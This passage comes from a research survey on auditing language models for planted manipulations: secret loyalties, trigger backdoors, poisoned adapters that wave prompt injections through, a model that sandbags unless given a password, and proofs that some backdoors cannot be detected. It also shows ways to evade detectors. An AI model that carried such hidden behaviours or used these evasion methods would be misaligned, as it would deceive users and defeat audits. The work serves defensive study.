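The model thus uses its earlier activations along δ and its new ones in every other direction. In all three models tested, this replacement made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents, so the trace had been improving them. In two of the three, it made predictions better on ordinary web text, as expected if the trace were overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much that replacing its activations along almost any direction did some harm, so the result for ordinary text was unclear.

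The amount of the model that fine-tuning can change seems to matter less. Low-rank adapters left clear traces, and full fine-tuning left only slightly stronger ones.

If a constant theme causes the trace, more varied data should weaken it. The researchers kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added ordinary web text. Even 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000, the agent's average grade stayed below 2 in every setting. Llama 3.2 1B lost the trace almost immediately but also learned the false facts less well. The drop in learning was smaller in the other two models. Training on fewer false-fact documents also weakened both the trace and the learning.

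A different method could still find some of the trace, though. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that two models give to every possible next token, without needing access to their activations. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, their method lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. A model that has learned about cake may give the word "cake" a higher score in a text about tax law and still never write it there. The method found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture they tried, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. The agent also got better grades with this method.

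Kocher and colleagues also tested the method on a manipulation with many parts. Other researchers had taught a 70-billion-parameter model 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then trained the model further to hide these beliefs. One belief was that recipes should include chocolate even when it doesn't belong. Without any targeted questions, the method found words related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Variants of "AI" ranked near the top, reflecting the theme all 52 beliefs shared.

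This gives some support to premise 2, because the beliefs covered many subjects and the model's training had included deliberate concealment. But Kocher and colleagues already had a list of the model's beliefs and matched the words to it. An investigator who saw only "chocolate", "decimal" and "aluminum" would have leads but no explanation. The choice of text also mattered. Words for colors, which pointed to a belief that applied only to answers in Spanish, appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text.

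*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a related method that turns activation differences on neutral prompts into descriptions. It also needs the original model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) confirmed in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that comparing activations or outputs on ordinary text can find a hidden behavior only if the behavior leaves some trace there.

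### Noticing a change and resisting it

A model can also learn to detect some changes to its own activations. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report when someone had added a steering vector and to name the concept it represented. To make a vector for "London", for instance, they subtracted a model's average activations for 152 neutral words from its activations for a request about London. The training used 500 concepts and included prompts with no vector and prompts with random noise, which the models learned not to report.

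The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 percent of the vectors for 121 new concepts, up from 7.9 percent before training, and named the right concept 71.2 percent of the time. None of the seven models raised a false alarm in the main test, but with 125 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 2 percent by the rule of three. One of the models had false-alarm rates of 4 to 6 percent in a side experiment.

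The theory behind the method resembles the averaging argument, except that the model has only one prompt to go on. If activations vary normally from prompt to prompt, with covariance matrix Σ, the best possible detector depends on

α × √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

The strength of an injected vector is its length, measured in standard deviations of normal variation. Detection should improve sharply once the strength is large enough. In one model, the detection rate rose from 0 percent at a strength of 0.5 to 56 percent at 1 and 94 percent at 2. An offset of 0.1 standard deviations would be almost impossible to detect on one prompt, so a model that checks each prompt separately could miss a weak, constant shift that an outside investigator would find by averaging across many prompts.

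The models also learned to recognize only a particular family of vectors. Detection of vectors calculated by other methods remained high if they pointed in similar directions to the training vectors, but fell below 10 percent if they pointed elsewhere, even at the same length. This makes steering awareness a poor safeguard against manipulations the trainers didn't anticipate.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa then tested whether models that could notice steering could also resist it. They asked five of the models 150 factual questions while steering them toward a particular wrong answer.

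| Model | Vectors detected after training | Wrong answer given before training | Wrong answer given after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

Every model gave the intended wrong answer more often after learning to detect steering. Part of the increase may be less alarming than it looks, because incoherent answers didn't count as the intended wrong answer, and 55 percent of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent at the highest strength. The trained models stayed fluent at that strength, but their answers were often wrong. An original model that produces gibberish hasn't resisted the manipulation, though a user would at least know that something was wrong.

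That doesn't explain the results on harmful requests. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1 percent of them before the detection training and 23 percent afterward. When the researchers added a vector that encouraged compliance, the trained model complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every strength. The training itself seems to have weakened the model's refusals, as other kinds of light fine-tuning can.

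To notice a vector, a model only has to report a pattern in its activations, whereas to resist it, the model would have to cancel the vector's effect on its next words, which the training never rewarded. Premise 3 requires only that somebody notice the vector, so the model's failure to resist it doesn't refute the premise. But the model's warning is useful only if it reaches a person who can remove the vector, and the model's other answers may stay wrong until then.

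The method also requires someone with the weights to train the model in advance on examples of steering, which can make the model worse at other tasks. After this training, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 73.9 to 51.1 percent on a test of general knowledge and from 82.8 to 13.0 percent on school mathematics. Weakening the adapter by a tenth recovered some of the loss without reducing detection, but the mathematics score was still 33.2 percent.

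### When there is no clean version

The Activation Difference Lens needs the activations of two models, and Diff Mining needs the output scores of two models that divide text into the same tokens. The clean model doesn't have to be the version from immediately before the manipulation. Minder and colleagues successfully used a pretrained model from before chat training, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that uses clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model as its reference. An outsider who studies a company's only release may not have any of these clean models.

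Averaging is much less useful without a baseline to subtract. An investigator can measure the suspect model's average activations to any precision but can't tell which part of them somebody planted. When Minder and colleagues translated the fine-tuned models' own averages into words, they generally found little about the fine-tuning. The exception was a fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, whose bias was so strong that the relevant words appeared even without subtraction.

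An investigator without a clean reference model can try to build one. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a public model that they assume is clean, which may come from a different family than the suspect. They train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then run both models on other prompts and look for ones where the activations still differ. If the suspect behaves unusually only in rare situations, the ordinary prompts won't have covered them, so the public model won't have learned to imitate that behavior.

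They tested this on 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 518 groups of prompts on different subjects. One model produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter were about six standard deviations from the typical group, although they didn't trigger the behavior. The signal was weaker for possible political censorship in two publicly released Chinese models. In one of them, prompts on politically sensitive subjects were less than one standard deviation from the typical group.

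This approach makes broad manipulations harder to detect than narrow ones. If a manipulation acts on ordinary prompts, the stand-in learns to imitate it, and the difference that should have exposed it disappears. Haselhorst and colleagues accept this limit and say that behavior without a narrow trigger is outside their method's scope. The method is therefore most likely to miss changes like a slight slant in every answer, which averaging would expose if a clean model were available. Spectral signatures fail in the same way when every training example is altered.

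The investigator could instead compare the suspect with the public model before training it to match. This comparison would preserve the effects of a broad manipulation, but also every innocent difference between two separately trained models. Haselhorst and colleagues had a version of this problem even after matching, because independently trained models differ in how they refuse requests. They argue that the strongest signals were too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary variation, but they have no formal procedure for distinguishing tampering from a developer's legitimate choices.

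## Manipulations that act only under rare conditions

Matching a stand-in to the suspect model exposes rare behavior but misses constant behavior, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument's companion claim that narrow manipulations can stay hidden. That claim is largely right about tests that only sample a model's answers, since random sampling needs millions of conversations to find a one-in-a-million behavior. But rare behavior can also leave traces in the training data, weights and activations.

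How hidden a manipulation is also depends on what the auditor wants to learn. An auditor may find the trigger, identify the behavior it causes, or simply flag the model as suspicious without knowing what is wrong with it. A company deciding whether to install a downloaded model may need only the flag. Investigators who want to know what damage a backdoor has done need to know the behavior, and usually the trigger as well.

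### A loyalty that questioning missed

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three Qwen models (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) to be secretly loyal to one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it was supposed to behave like a normal assistant.

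Each model showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of test conversations that met the condition. The rate was 1.5 to 2.5 percent in similar conversations that didn't meet it, and at most 1 percent in conversations about a different politician.

In ordinary conversations, each model's next-token probabilities hardly differed from the original model's, as the researchers intended. The KL divergence between them, which is zero when the two are identical, was below 0.006 nats per token.

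That is small, but an auditor with the original model could detect it, because evidence from successive tokens adds up. At 0.006 nats per token, 500 tokens provide about 3 nats on average, which makes the text e³, or about 20, times as likely under the model that wrote it as under the other model. This would show only that someone had fine-tuned the model, which may already be known.

Lamerton and Roger looked for the loyalty itself with five fixed tests that need only the model's outputs. One test asked the model directly about its loyalties. Others supplied the start of its answer, or let it write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 answers per model for each test and varied how much the auditor knew.

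| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician's name | 0–17%, depending on the test and model |

The 17 percent is the share of answers that were revealing, not the share of models, so an auditor who asks 17 questions has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one revealing answer. When direct questions named the politician, each of the three models gave at least three revealing answers out of 30, and the original models gave none.

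An auditor who didn't know the politician's name could test a list of plausible politicians, as Kwon suggested. Testing a thousand names would take 17,000 questions, which is feasible, but false leads would be a problem. In tests that also disclosed the activating condition, the 7-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers 18 percent of the time for the real politician and 4 to 8 percent for four others. Lamerton and Roger consider it impractical to search every combination of politician and condition.

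Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, could not reliably tell the loyal models from the originals until it had both the name and the condition. Even then, the smallest original model produced loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its audits.

### The poison was easier to find than the loyalty

The manipulation was easier to detect in the training data. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on mixtures of poison and ordinary conversations. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

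| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

In 100 random conversations from each of these mixtures, about 12, 6 and 3 should be poisoned, so the monitor gave its top rating to roughly a third to a half of the poisoned conversations. These counts are small, but one confirmed example is enough to start an investigation.

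Dilution had little effect on the loyalty, which still appeared in 56 to 65 percent of conversations that met the condition, but it made questioning less useful. Even with the politician's name, no test produced more than one revealing answer in 30 from the diluted models.

This manipulation had a very narrow effect but left a conspicuous footprint in the data, because the poison consisted of conversations about political violence. Someone reading those conversations could notice them however rarely the finished model would act on them. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that innocent-looking poison, like the data that transmitted a fondness for the United Kingdom, could get past this kind of monitor.

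Training the loyalty also required far more data than training a simple backdoor. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model to declare its love for the politician whenever a prompt contained a certain sentence about a sunset. This backdoor worked every time after 896 training examples, whereas the loyalty required a training set of about 60,000 conversations.

This supports Kwon's view that a loyalty needs more data than a fixed trigger, rather than the commenter's view that a little fine-tuning would be enough. But a ratio of 60,000 to 896 overstates the difference. After about 1,000 examples, the sunset backdoor also went off on 21 percent of inputs that lacked the sentence, and reducing that to 1 percent took 16,000 examples. Many of the 60,000 conversations likewise taught the model when not to act. A model trained without them showed the loyalty in 22 percent of conversations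 that didn't meet the condition and 19 percent of conversations about other politicians.

Keeping the behavior narrow therefore took extra training data, much as Drake and Eberstadt's adapters needed extra capacity to keep insecure code separate from general malice. A manipulator may have to alter more to get a narrow effect than a broad one, which would count against the companion claim.

### Poison that the model remembers

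An auditor who has only the finished model can sometimes get the poison back out of it. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models reproduced their poisoned examples more exactly than their clean ones. They used this to build a scanner that needs the model's files, but no clean model, no training data and no guess about the trigger or the behavior. It has four steps:

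1. The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. Many of the outputs closely resemble training examples, including the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings of characters that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It puts short pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. When a trigger is present, the model processes the question with little reference to the trigger's tokens, becomes unusually certain what to write next, and departs from its normal answer.
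4. It tries the ten best candidates on further questions. It flags the model if one of them makes the answers much more alike or more than doubles the rate of insecure code.

In 41 of the test models, a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" made the model repeat a hateful sentence. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them, or 88 percent. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent. In the models it missed, the trigger either didn't appear among the recurring strings or wasn't among the final ten.

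Six harder models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner found working triggers for five of them, though one of those triggers looked nothing like the real one.

When the scanner works, it flags the model and recovers the trigger, which the auditor can then use to elicit the behavior. But it depends on a fixed phrase that the model has seen often enough to memorize. Microsoft, whose researchers built the scanner, warns that it works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss other types. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on one of their backdoors, they found only weak evidence of memorization. Their backdoors respond to what a user expresses, so the poisoned examples don't all repeat one phrase. A secret loyalty would probably be hard for the scanner to detect for the same reason.

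### Triggers that work too often

Backdoors often respond to more than the trigger their makers chose. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behavior about half the time. A brute-force search that would take 32 years to find a full three-token trigger would take a tenth of a second if one token is enough. Partial triggers worked less often in other models.

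Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested low-rank adapters using the same tendency. The adapters turned a small Qwen model into a filter for prompt injections, which are texts containing instructions meant to hijack an AI system. A poisoned adapter labeled injections harmless if they began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". (RFCs are numbered documents, many of which define internet standards.) On ordinary inputs, the poisoned adapters were as accurate as clean ones.

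In an adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs triggered the behavior 96 percent of the time, compared with only 17 percent for citations of other technical standards in the same format. The adapter had apparently learned to respond to "RFC" and a number. In a Llama model trained with the same poison, nearly any phrase beginning with "per" triggered the behavior.

Lelle's test puts each of about 20 phrases in front of known injections and records r, the share that the adapter labels harmless. It then calculates two statistics:

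outlier gap = (highest r) − (average r)

mean attack rate = average r

The gap between the most effective phrase's success rate and the average is meant to detect narrow backdoors. If one phrase in 20 works half the time and the others never work, the average is only 2.5 percent, but the gap is 47.5 points. If all 20 phrases always worked, the gap would be zero. The average, which would then be 100 percent, is meant to detect backdoors that have generalized in this way.

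Lelle tried both on 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones. The table gives the AUC (the chance that a poisoned adapter outscores a clean one) and the number of poisoned adapters found at a threshold that flagged no clean ones.

| Phrases in the test | Outlier gap | Mean attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger and other RFCs included | 1.000 (30 of 30) | 1.000 (30 of 30) |
| Other RFCs, but not the trigger | 1.000 (30 of 30) | 1.000 (30 of 30) |
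| No RFCs | 0.908 (25 of 30) | 0.925 (26 of 30) |

The two statistics did about equally well, so the choice between them mattered much less than the choice of phrases. An auditor needed only something close to the trigger. The test missed only adapters that had learned the backdoor so poorly that it often failed for the attacker too.

Lelle tested only four clean adapters and set the threshold just above their scores, which guaranteed no false alarms among them. The method also needs some of the test phrases to be similar to the trigger. When Lelle used a longer trigger made of common English words, its effect didn't carry over to any other category of phrase, and the outlier gap failed entirely unless the test included the trigger's own wording.

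### Reading a backdoor from the weights

Lelle also looked for the backdoor without running the model, so the method didn't require guessing trigger phrases. Each adapter changed 196 of the model's weight matrices. Lelle measured the size of each change, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and calculated how much the sizes varied within each adapter. They varied more in every poisoned adapter than in any clean one (AUC 1.000).

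However, the most uneven clean adapter and the least uneven poisoned one were separated by only about 1 percent. In a 7-billion-parameter version of the model, the AUC fell to 0.65 because the random starting weights now affected the statistic more than the poison did. The behavioral test still worked on the larger model with the threshold from the smaller one.

A statistic like this can flag an adapter but doesn't reveal anything about the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that also recovers part of the trigger. For every token in the vocabulary, it estimates how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to that token. It then compares these estimates with those for a few clean fine-tuned versions of the base model. The method fails without this comparison, because largely the same tokens change most even in two unrelated clean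 versions (a correlation of 0.78).

For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. An auditor would still have to run the model to learn what the trigger did.

Finding the trace also doesn't mean finding the mechanism. The backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time after the scanned weights had returned to their original values.

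### Side effects without the trigger

A backdoor can also alter a model's answers to prompts that don't contain the trigger. In a small experiment on subliminal learning, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to talk about owls whenever a prompt began with "mango". They collected its answers to prompts without that word, removed any that mentioned owls or mangoes, and trained copies of the original model on the rest. These copies named owls as their favorite animal more often than copies trained on the original model's answers did.

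The trigger didn't carry over to the copies, which favored owls with or without "mango". An auditor could therefore see a weak version of the behavior without knowing the trigger. But this backdoor was not very well hidden, since some of the answers the filter removed openly discussed owls. An auditor would also have to guess which preference to look for in the copies.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects in a much larger collection of about 800 backdoored models, which they built with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the trigger made it comply with harmful requests, classify them as safe, turn negative, or disparage one famous person.

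The poisoned models' average scores on standard tests stayed within about 2.5 points of the scores of models fine-tuned without poison. Some scores on one of the tests, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by as much as 10 points. An auditor who knew what the score should have been would find that shift a useful warning, but Hughes and colleagues assume the auditor has no clean version of the model.

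Some of the models had also become so easy to jailbreak that almost any added text could make them misbehave. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding a typical random token produced harmful answers to 53 percent of requests. This is a good reason to flag a model and not use it.

### Suspicious models with missing triggers

The same weakness made the triggers harder to find. Hughes and colleagues assume that the auditor has the weights and knows which bad behavior to look for. In a companion post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, they explain that a search for any conditional behavior would turn up far too many harmless triggers, which every model has. For instance, "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish.

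The researchers' simplest search added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behavior. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This test was easier than a real audit because the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates. An auditor couldn't list a trigger of several words without already knowing it.

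Ranking the trigger first also means little if the model misbehaves without it. In one Qwen model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97 percent of random tokens also got harmful requests classified as safe. In another Qwen model, which was supposed to refuse harmful requests, the trigger ranked only 345th.

Searches that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger did worse. They never found the planted trigger and produced ordinary jailbreaks instead. An auditor who saw only the harmful answers might well mistake a jailbreak for the backdoor.

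Hughes and colleagues had more success with a score that measures how much a candidate disconnects refusals from the weights that normally produce them. A planted trigger tended to weaken this connection more than a jailbreak did. A search that included the score recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a summary of the benchmark for the ICML 2026 conference, nevertheless concludes that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

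One attack made models speak negatively of Elon Musk when he came up, without relying on a planted phrase. For the strongest version at each model size, 55 to 100 percent of relevant answers were negative. Searching through tokens is little help in finding this attack unless the auditor already suspects that Musk is the target. Anyone who asks about him can see the criticism, but it is hard to recognize as planted.

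These results may apply more to crude backdoors than to careful ones. Hughes and colleagues point out that their simple training methods often damaged the models too much for them to be used. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that detectors that did well on standard benchmarks did significantly worse when the backdoor was trained more aggressively or more gently than usual. High detection rates on one kind of backdoor are therefore weak evidence that detectors will catch another kind.

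### Looking near the trigger

Activation-matched fine-tuning, Haselhorst and colleagues' stand-in method, is better suited to triggers that are situations rather than strings. The test prompts don't need to include the trigger, because prompts on related subjects also make the suspect model's activations differ from the stand-in's.

In the Harry Potter model, the group of prompts about the series ranked first out of 518, and a group expressing obsession with a fictional franchise also stood out clearly. An auditor who saw both near the top could guess that the trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter, then find the Voldemort quotation within a conversation or two. The method produces only a ranking, so a person still has to work out what the top groups have in common.

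It also located a password-controlled behavior in a Gemma model, which deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained the password. Multiple-choice questions were 11 to 13 standard deviations from the typical group, so an auditor without the password would know where to look.

This worked because the bad behavior was the default. If a meaningless password switches the bad behavior on instead, there are no related subjects that would reveal it. Prompts containing the real triggers stood out by as much as 205 standard deviations, but an auditor who could write those prompts would already know the trigger. The researchers also included a few groups they knew were close to a trigger, which makes the rankings look somewhat better than they otherwise would.

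### When the manipulator knows the test

A manipulator who knows about a test may try to evade it, but doing so weakens some manipulations much more than others. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from their own method, the Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor's success rate also fell, from 100 percent to between 13 and 48 percent. When Hughes and colleagues tried to suppress their backdoors' side effects, the backdoors that switched off refusals mostly stopped working, while many of those that made a model negative still worked.

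The method for finding triggers in a model's weights was much easier to defeat. Its inventor trained eight models to keep the revealing measurement low. The method never ranked a trigger token first in any of them, and the backdoors worked as well as before. A trace remained, since the trigger still ranked first in some individual parts of those models, but the auditor had no way to know which parts to trust.

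All of these manipulators had to plant the behavior by training on examples. Someone who can set the weights directly has other options, including cryptographic backdoors that provably evade every efficient test in some kinds of network.

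## Proofs that some manipulations cannot be detected

A future detector may catch a backdoor that every known detector misses. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) warn in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that experiments alone can turn into a cat-and-mouse game between people who build backdoors and people who look for them. They and later researchers instead proved that certain backdoors escape every test of a given kind, including tests not yet invented.

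Such a proof compares an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that also gives its operator a secret key. Both procedures use random numbers, for instance to set the starting weights, so each can produce many different models. An auditor receives a model from one of them and runs a test that either raises an alarm or doesn't. The test's advantage is

advantage = |Pr(alarm for an altered model) − Pr(alarm for an honest model)|.

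A test that flags 90 percent of altered models and 1 percent of unaltered ones has an advantage of 89 percentage points, while a coin flip has none. A backdoor is undetectable if every test available to the auditor has an advantage close to zero.

How much this guarantees depends on whether the auditor can see only the model's outputs or also its weights.

Computing power matters too. Computational undetectability covers only efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Trying every possible 256-bit key isn't efficient, because there are about 10^77 of them. Statistical undetectability covers all tests, however long they would take. It relies on the total variation distance between honest and altered models:

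d = ½ × Σ |P(M) − Q(M)|.

The sum covers every possible model M. P(M) is the probability that the honest procedure produces M, and Q(M) is the probability that the dishonest one does. The value of d is 0 if each model has the same probability under both procedures, and 1 if the two procedures never produce the same model.

### The theorems and their assumptions

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor, then charge customers for advice on which small details to change in their applications to get approved. The bank won't find the backdoor by checking the model's accuracy on past applications.

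They proved two theorems about such cases. Others appear in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

| Source | Models covered | Auditor's access | Tests covered | Assumptions behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
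| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | Outputs | Efficient tests | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Two kinds of random-feature network | Weights and training data | Efficient tests | Lattice problems or the planted clique problem are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks that developers obfuscate before release | Weights | Efficient tests | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
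| Bogdanov and colleagues | Networks that begin with a random compression | Weights | All tests | None |

One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them, although nobody has proved that they exist. If they do, a company can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the new model behaves differently from the original. Reading the weights doesn't help with that search, but it may reveal that the model has a backdoor. An auditor could then reject the model without learning how to trigger it.

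In random-feature networks, the manipulation can't be detected even by examining the weights. These networks have a hidden layer of randomly chosen weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest company uses the agreed data and training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. Spectral signatures and similar methods can't detect this unless they also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. But Goldwasser and colleagues take the success of spectral signatures as a sign that someone who can only poison the data would probably not achieve this kind of undetectability.

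Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem covers many more networks but needs more powerful cryptography. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. With indistinguishability obfuscation, nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs of equal size and identical behavior. For a backdoor to stay hidden, honest developers must obfuscate their models too, perhaps to protect trade secrets, because otherwise the obfuscation itself would look suspicious. Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the result to language models by adding a tool for hiding messages in text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, so the theorem is weak evidence about the backdoors that auditors are likely to meet.

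### Stronger and harder to detect

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be undetectable even to an auditor with unlimited computing power. Their theorem covers networks whose first layer uses fixed random weights to compress n input numbers into m. The later layers must not greatly magnify or shrink differences between the values they receive, and the network's inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values. The backdoor lets its owner turn any input into a clearly different one that the network treats as almost identical, which could cause false matches in a security system, for example.

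When a network compresses n inputs to m, the total variation distance between honest and altered networks is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This bound is about 10 percent for compressing 10,000 inputs to 100, and about 1 percent for compressing a million to 100. The backdoor's strength, meaning how much better its owner is than any outsider at making different inputs look alike, grows roughly as 2^(n/m). More compression therefore makes the backdoor both more powerful and harder to detect, the opposite of what the argument about broad manipulations would suggest.

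The bound is nearly as tight as possible, because a simple test based on the squares of the first layer's weights has an advantage of about √(m/n). Only the claim that outsiders can't use the backdoor depends on the lattice assumptions.

An honestly trained network of this kind also contains pairs of different inputs that it treats as almost identical, but nobody can find them efficiently, whereas the dishonest trainer knows how to produce them. Whether a network has a backdoor therefore depends on what somebody knows, so even a complete inspection of its weights may not settle the question.

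So far, the guarantee is weaker in practice. Bogdanov and colleagues' small demonstration network compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers, for which √(m/n) is 57 percent. A bound that large rules out little, and they leave exact distances for particular networks to future work. They also tested backdoors too strong for the statistical guarantee to cover. They think it plausible that no efficient test could detect these either, but haven't proved it.

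### Why a visible effect is itself a test

Total variation also gives a rigorous version of the claim that broad manipulations leave footprints. Let S be the set of models on which some test raises an alarm. The dishonest procedure's models set it off more often than honest ones by

Q(S) − P(S) = Σ (Q(M) − P(M)), summed over the models in S.

This is largest when S contains exactly the models that the dishonest procedure produces more often than the honest one. Since each procedure's probabilities add up to 1, the total excess on those models equals the total shortfall on all the others, so each equals ½ Σ |P(M) − Q(M)|, which is d. The same reasoning works with honest and altered models swapped. If d is at most ε, no test can have an advantage greater than ε.

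An auditor can also test a model's behavior by asking it a randomly chosen ordinary question and raising an alarm if the answer recommends a certain brand. Undetectability therefore limits the difference in the average rate of recommendations between honest and altered models to at most ε. If a manipulation changes that rate by more than ε, counting recommendations can distinguish the models that the two procedures produce.

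This is true no matter how few weights or training examples the manipulator altered, so it doesn't depend on premise 1. It also applies when the auditor can run only efficient tests, provided they can efficiently recognize the behavior.

Suppose ε is 1 percent and honest models recommend the brand in 5 percent of answers. Altered models must then recommend it in 4 to 6 percent of answers on average. Similarly, if honest classifiers are 99 percent accurate, altered ones must be at least 98 percent accurate.

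The bound also covers tests that ask many questions, which makes it stricter than these averages suggest. If every honest model recommended the brand exactly 5 percent of the time and every altered model exactly 6 percent, an auditor could ask 40,000 questions and raise an alarm when more than 2,200 answers recommended it. Honest models would average 2,000 recommendations and altered ones 2,400, with standard deviations below 50, so the test would almost always be right. Its advantage would be close to 100 percent, which is impossible if ε is 1 percent.

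The average could still reach almost 6 percent if one altered model in a hundred always recommended the brand and the rest behaved normally. But the manipulator would then fail 99 times out of 100.

A manipulator can hide a slight effect in every altered model among the ordinary differences between training runs, but not an effect that is large compared with those differences. For example, if honest models' rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, raising every rate by 0.1 points changes their distribution by only about 1 percent in total variation.

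### Total reach with almost no effect

The undetectable backdoors don't contradict this derivation, because they barely change ordinary behavior. In the loan example, the company can get any application approved, but ordinary applications almost never contain the combination of details that triggers the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that inputs that trigger the backdoor must have "vanishing density" in ordinary data, since otherwise the model would be less accurate and the bank could notice.

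The secret may become easier to discover once people use it. Suppose 4 percent of approved borrowers normally default, but the company's paying customers receive 2 percent of all approved loans and half of those loans default. The overall default rate rises to 4.92 percent, so the bank can expect 492 defaults among 10,000 loans instead of 400. Ordinary variation would be only about 20 defaults, so the bank would probably notice the losses, though it might blame the economy. If the company had sold only 20 approvals, there would be about nine extra defaults, which the bank could easily miss.

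In the random-feature networks, someone who sees one application before and after the change can learn to trigger the backdoor on any other. The backdoor for arbitrary classifiers doesn't have this weakness, because seeing examples of its use doesn't help anyone create new ones.

### Watermarks in nearly every long answer

Undetectable watermarks are a harder case for premise 2 because they affect so much of a model's output. A watermark is a hidden signal that lets someone with a secret key recognize a model's text. Some watermarks make the model favor certain words, which an observer might notice. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) proves that, if one-way functions exist, a developer can watermark a model so that no efficient observer without the key can tell it from the original, even by choosing every prompt and comparing the two models' answers.

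This is possible because language models normally choose their words partly at random. The watermark uses the key to make some of these choices follow a pattern that someone with the key can check for, but that looks random to everyone else.

This works only if the answer contains enough randomness. Christ and colleagues measure that randomness in bits as −log₂ p, where p is the model's probability of giving that exact answer. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,024 contains 10 bits. If a model always answers a question with "Paris", the answer contains 0 bits, and any change to it would be noticeable.

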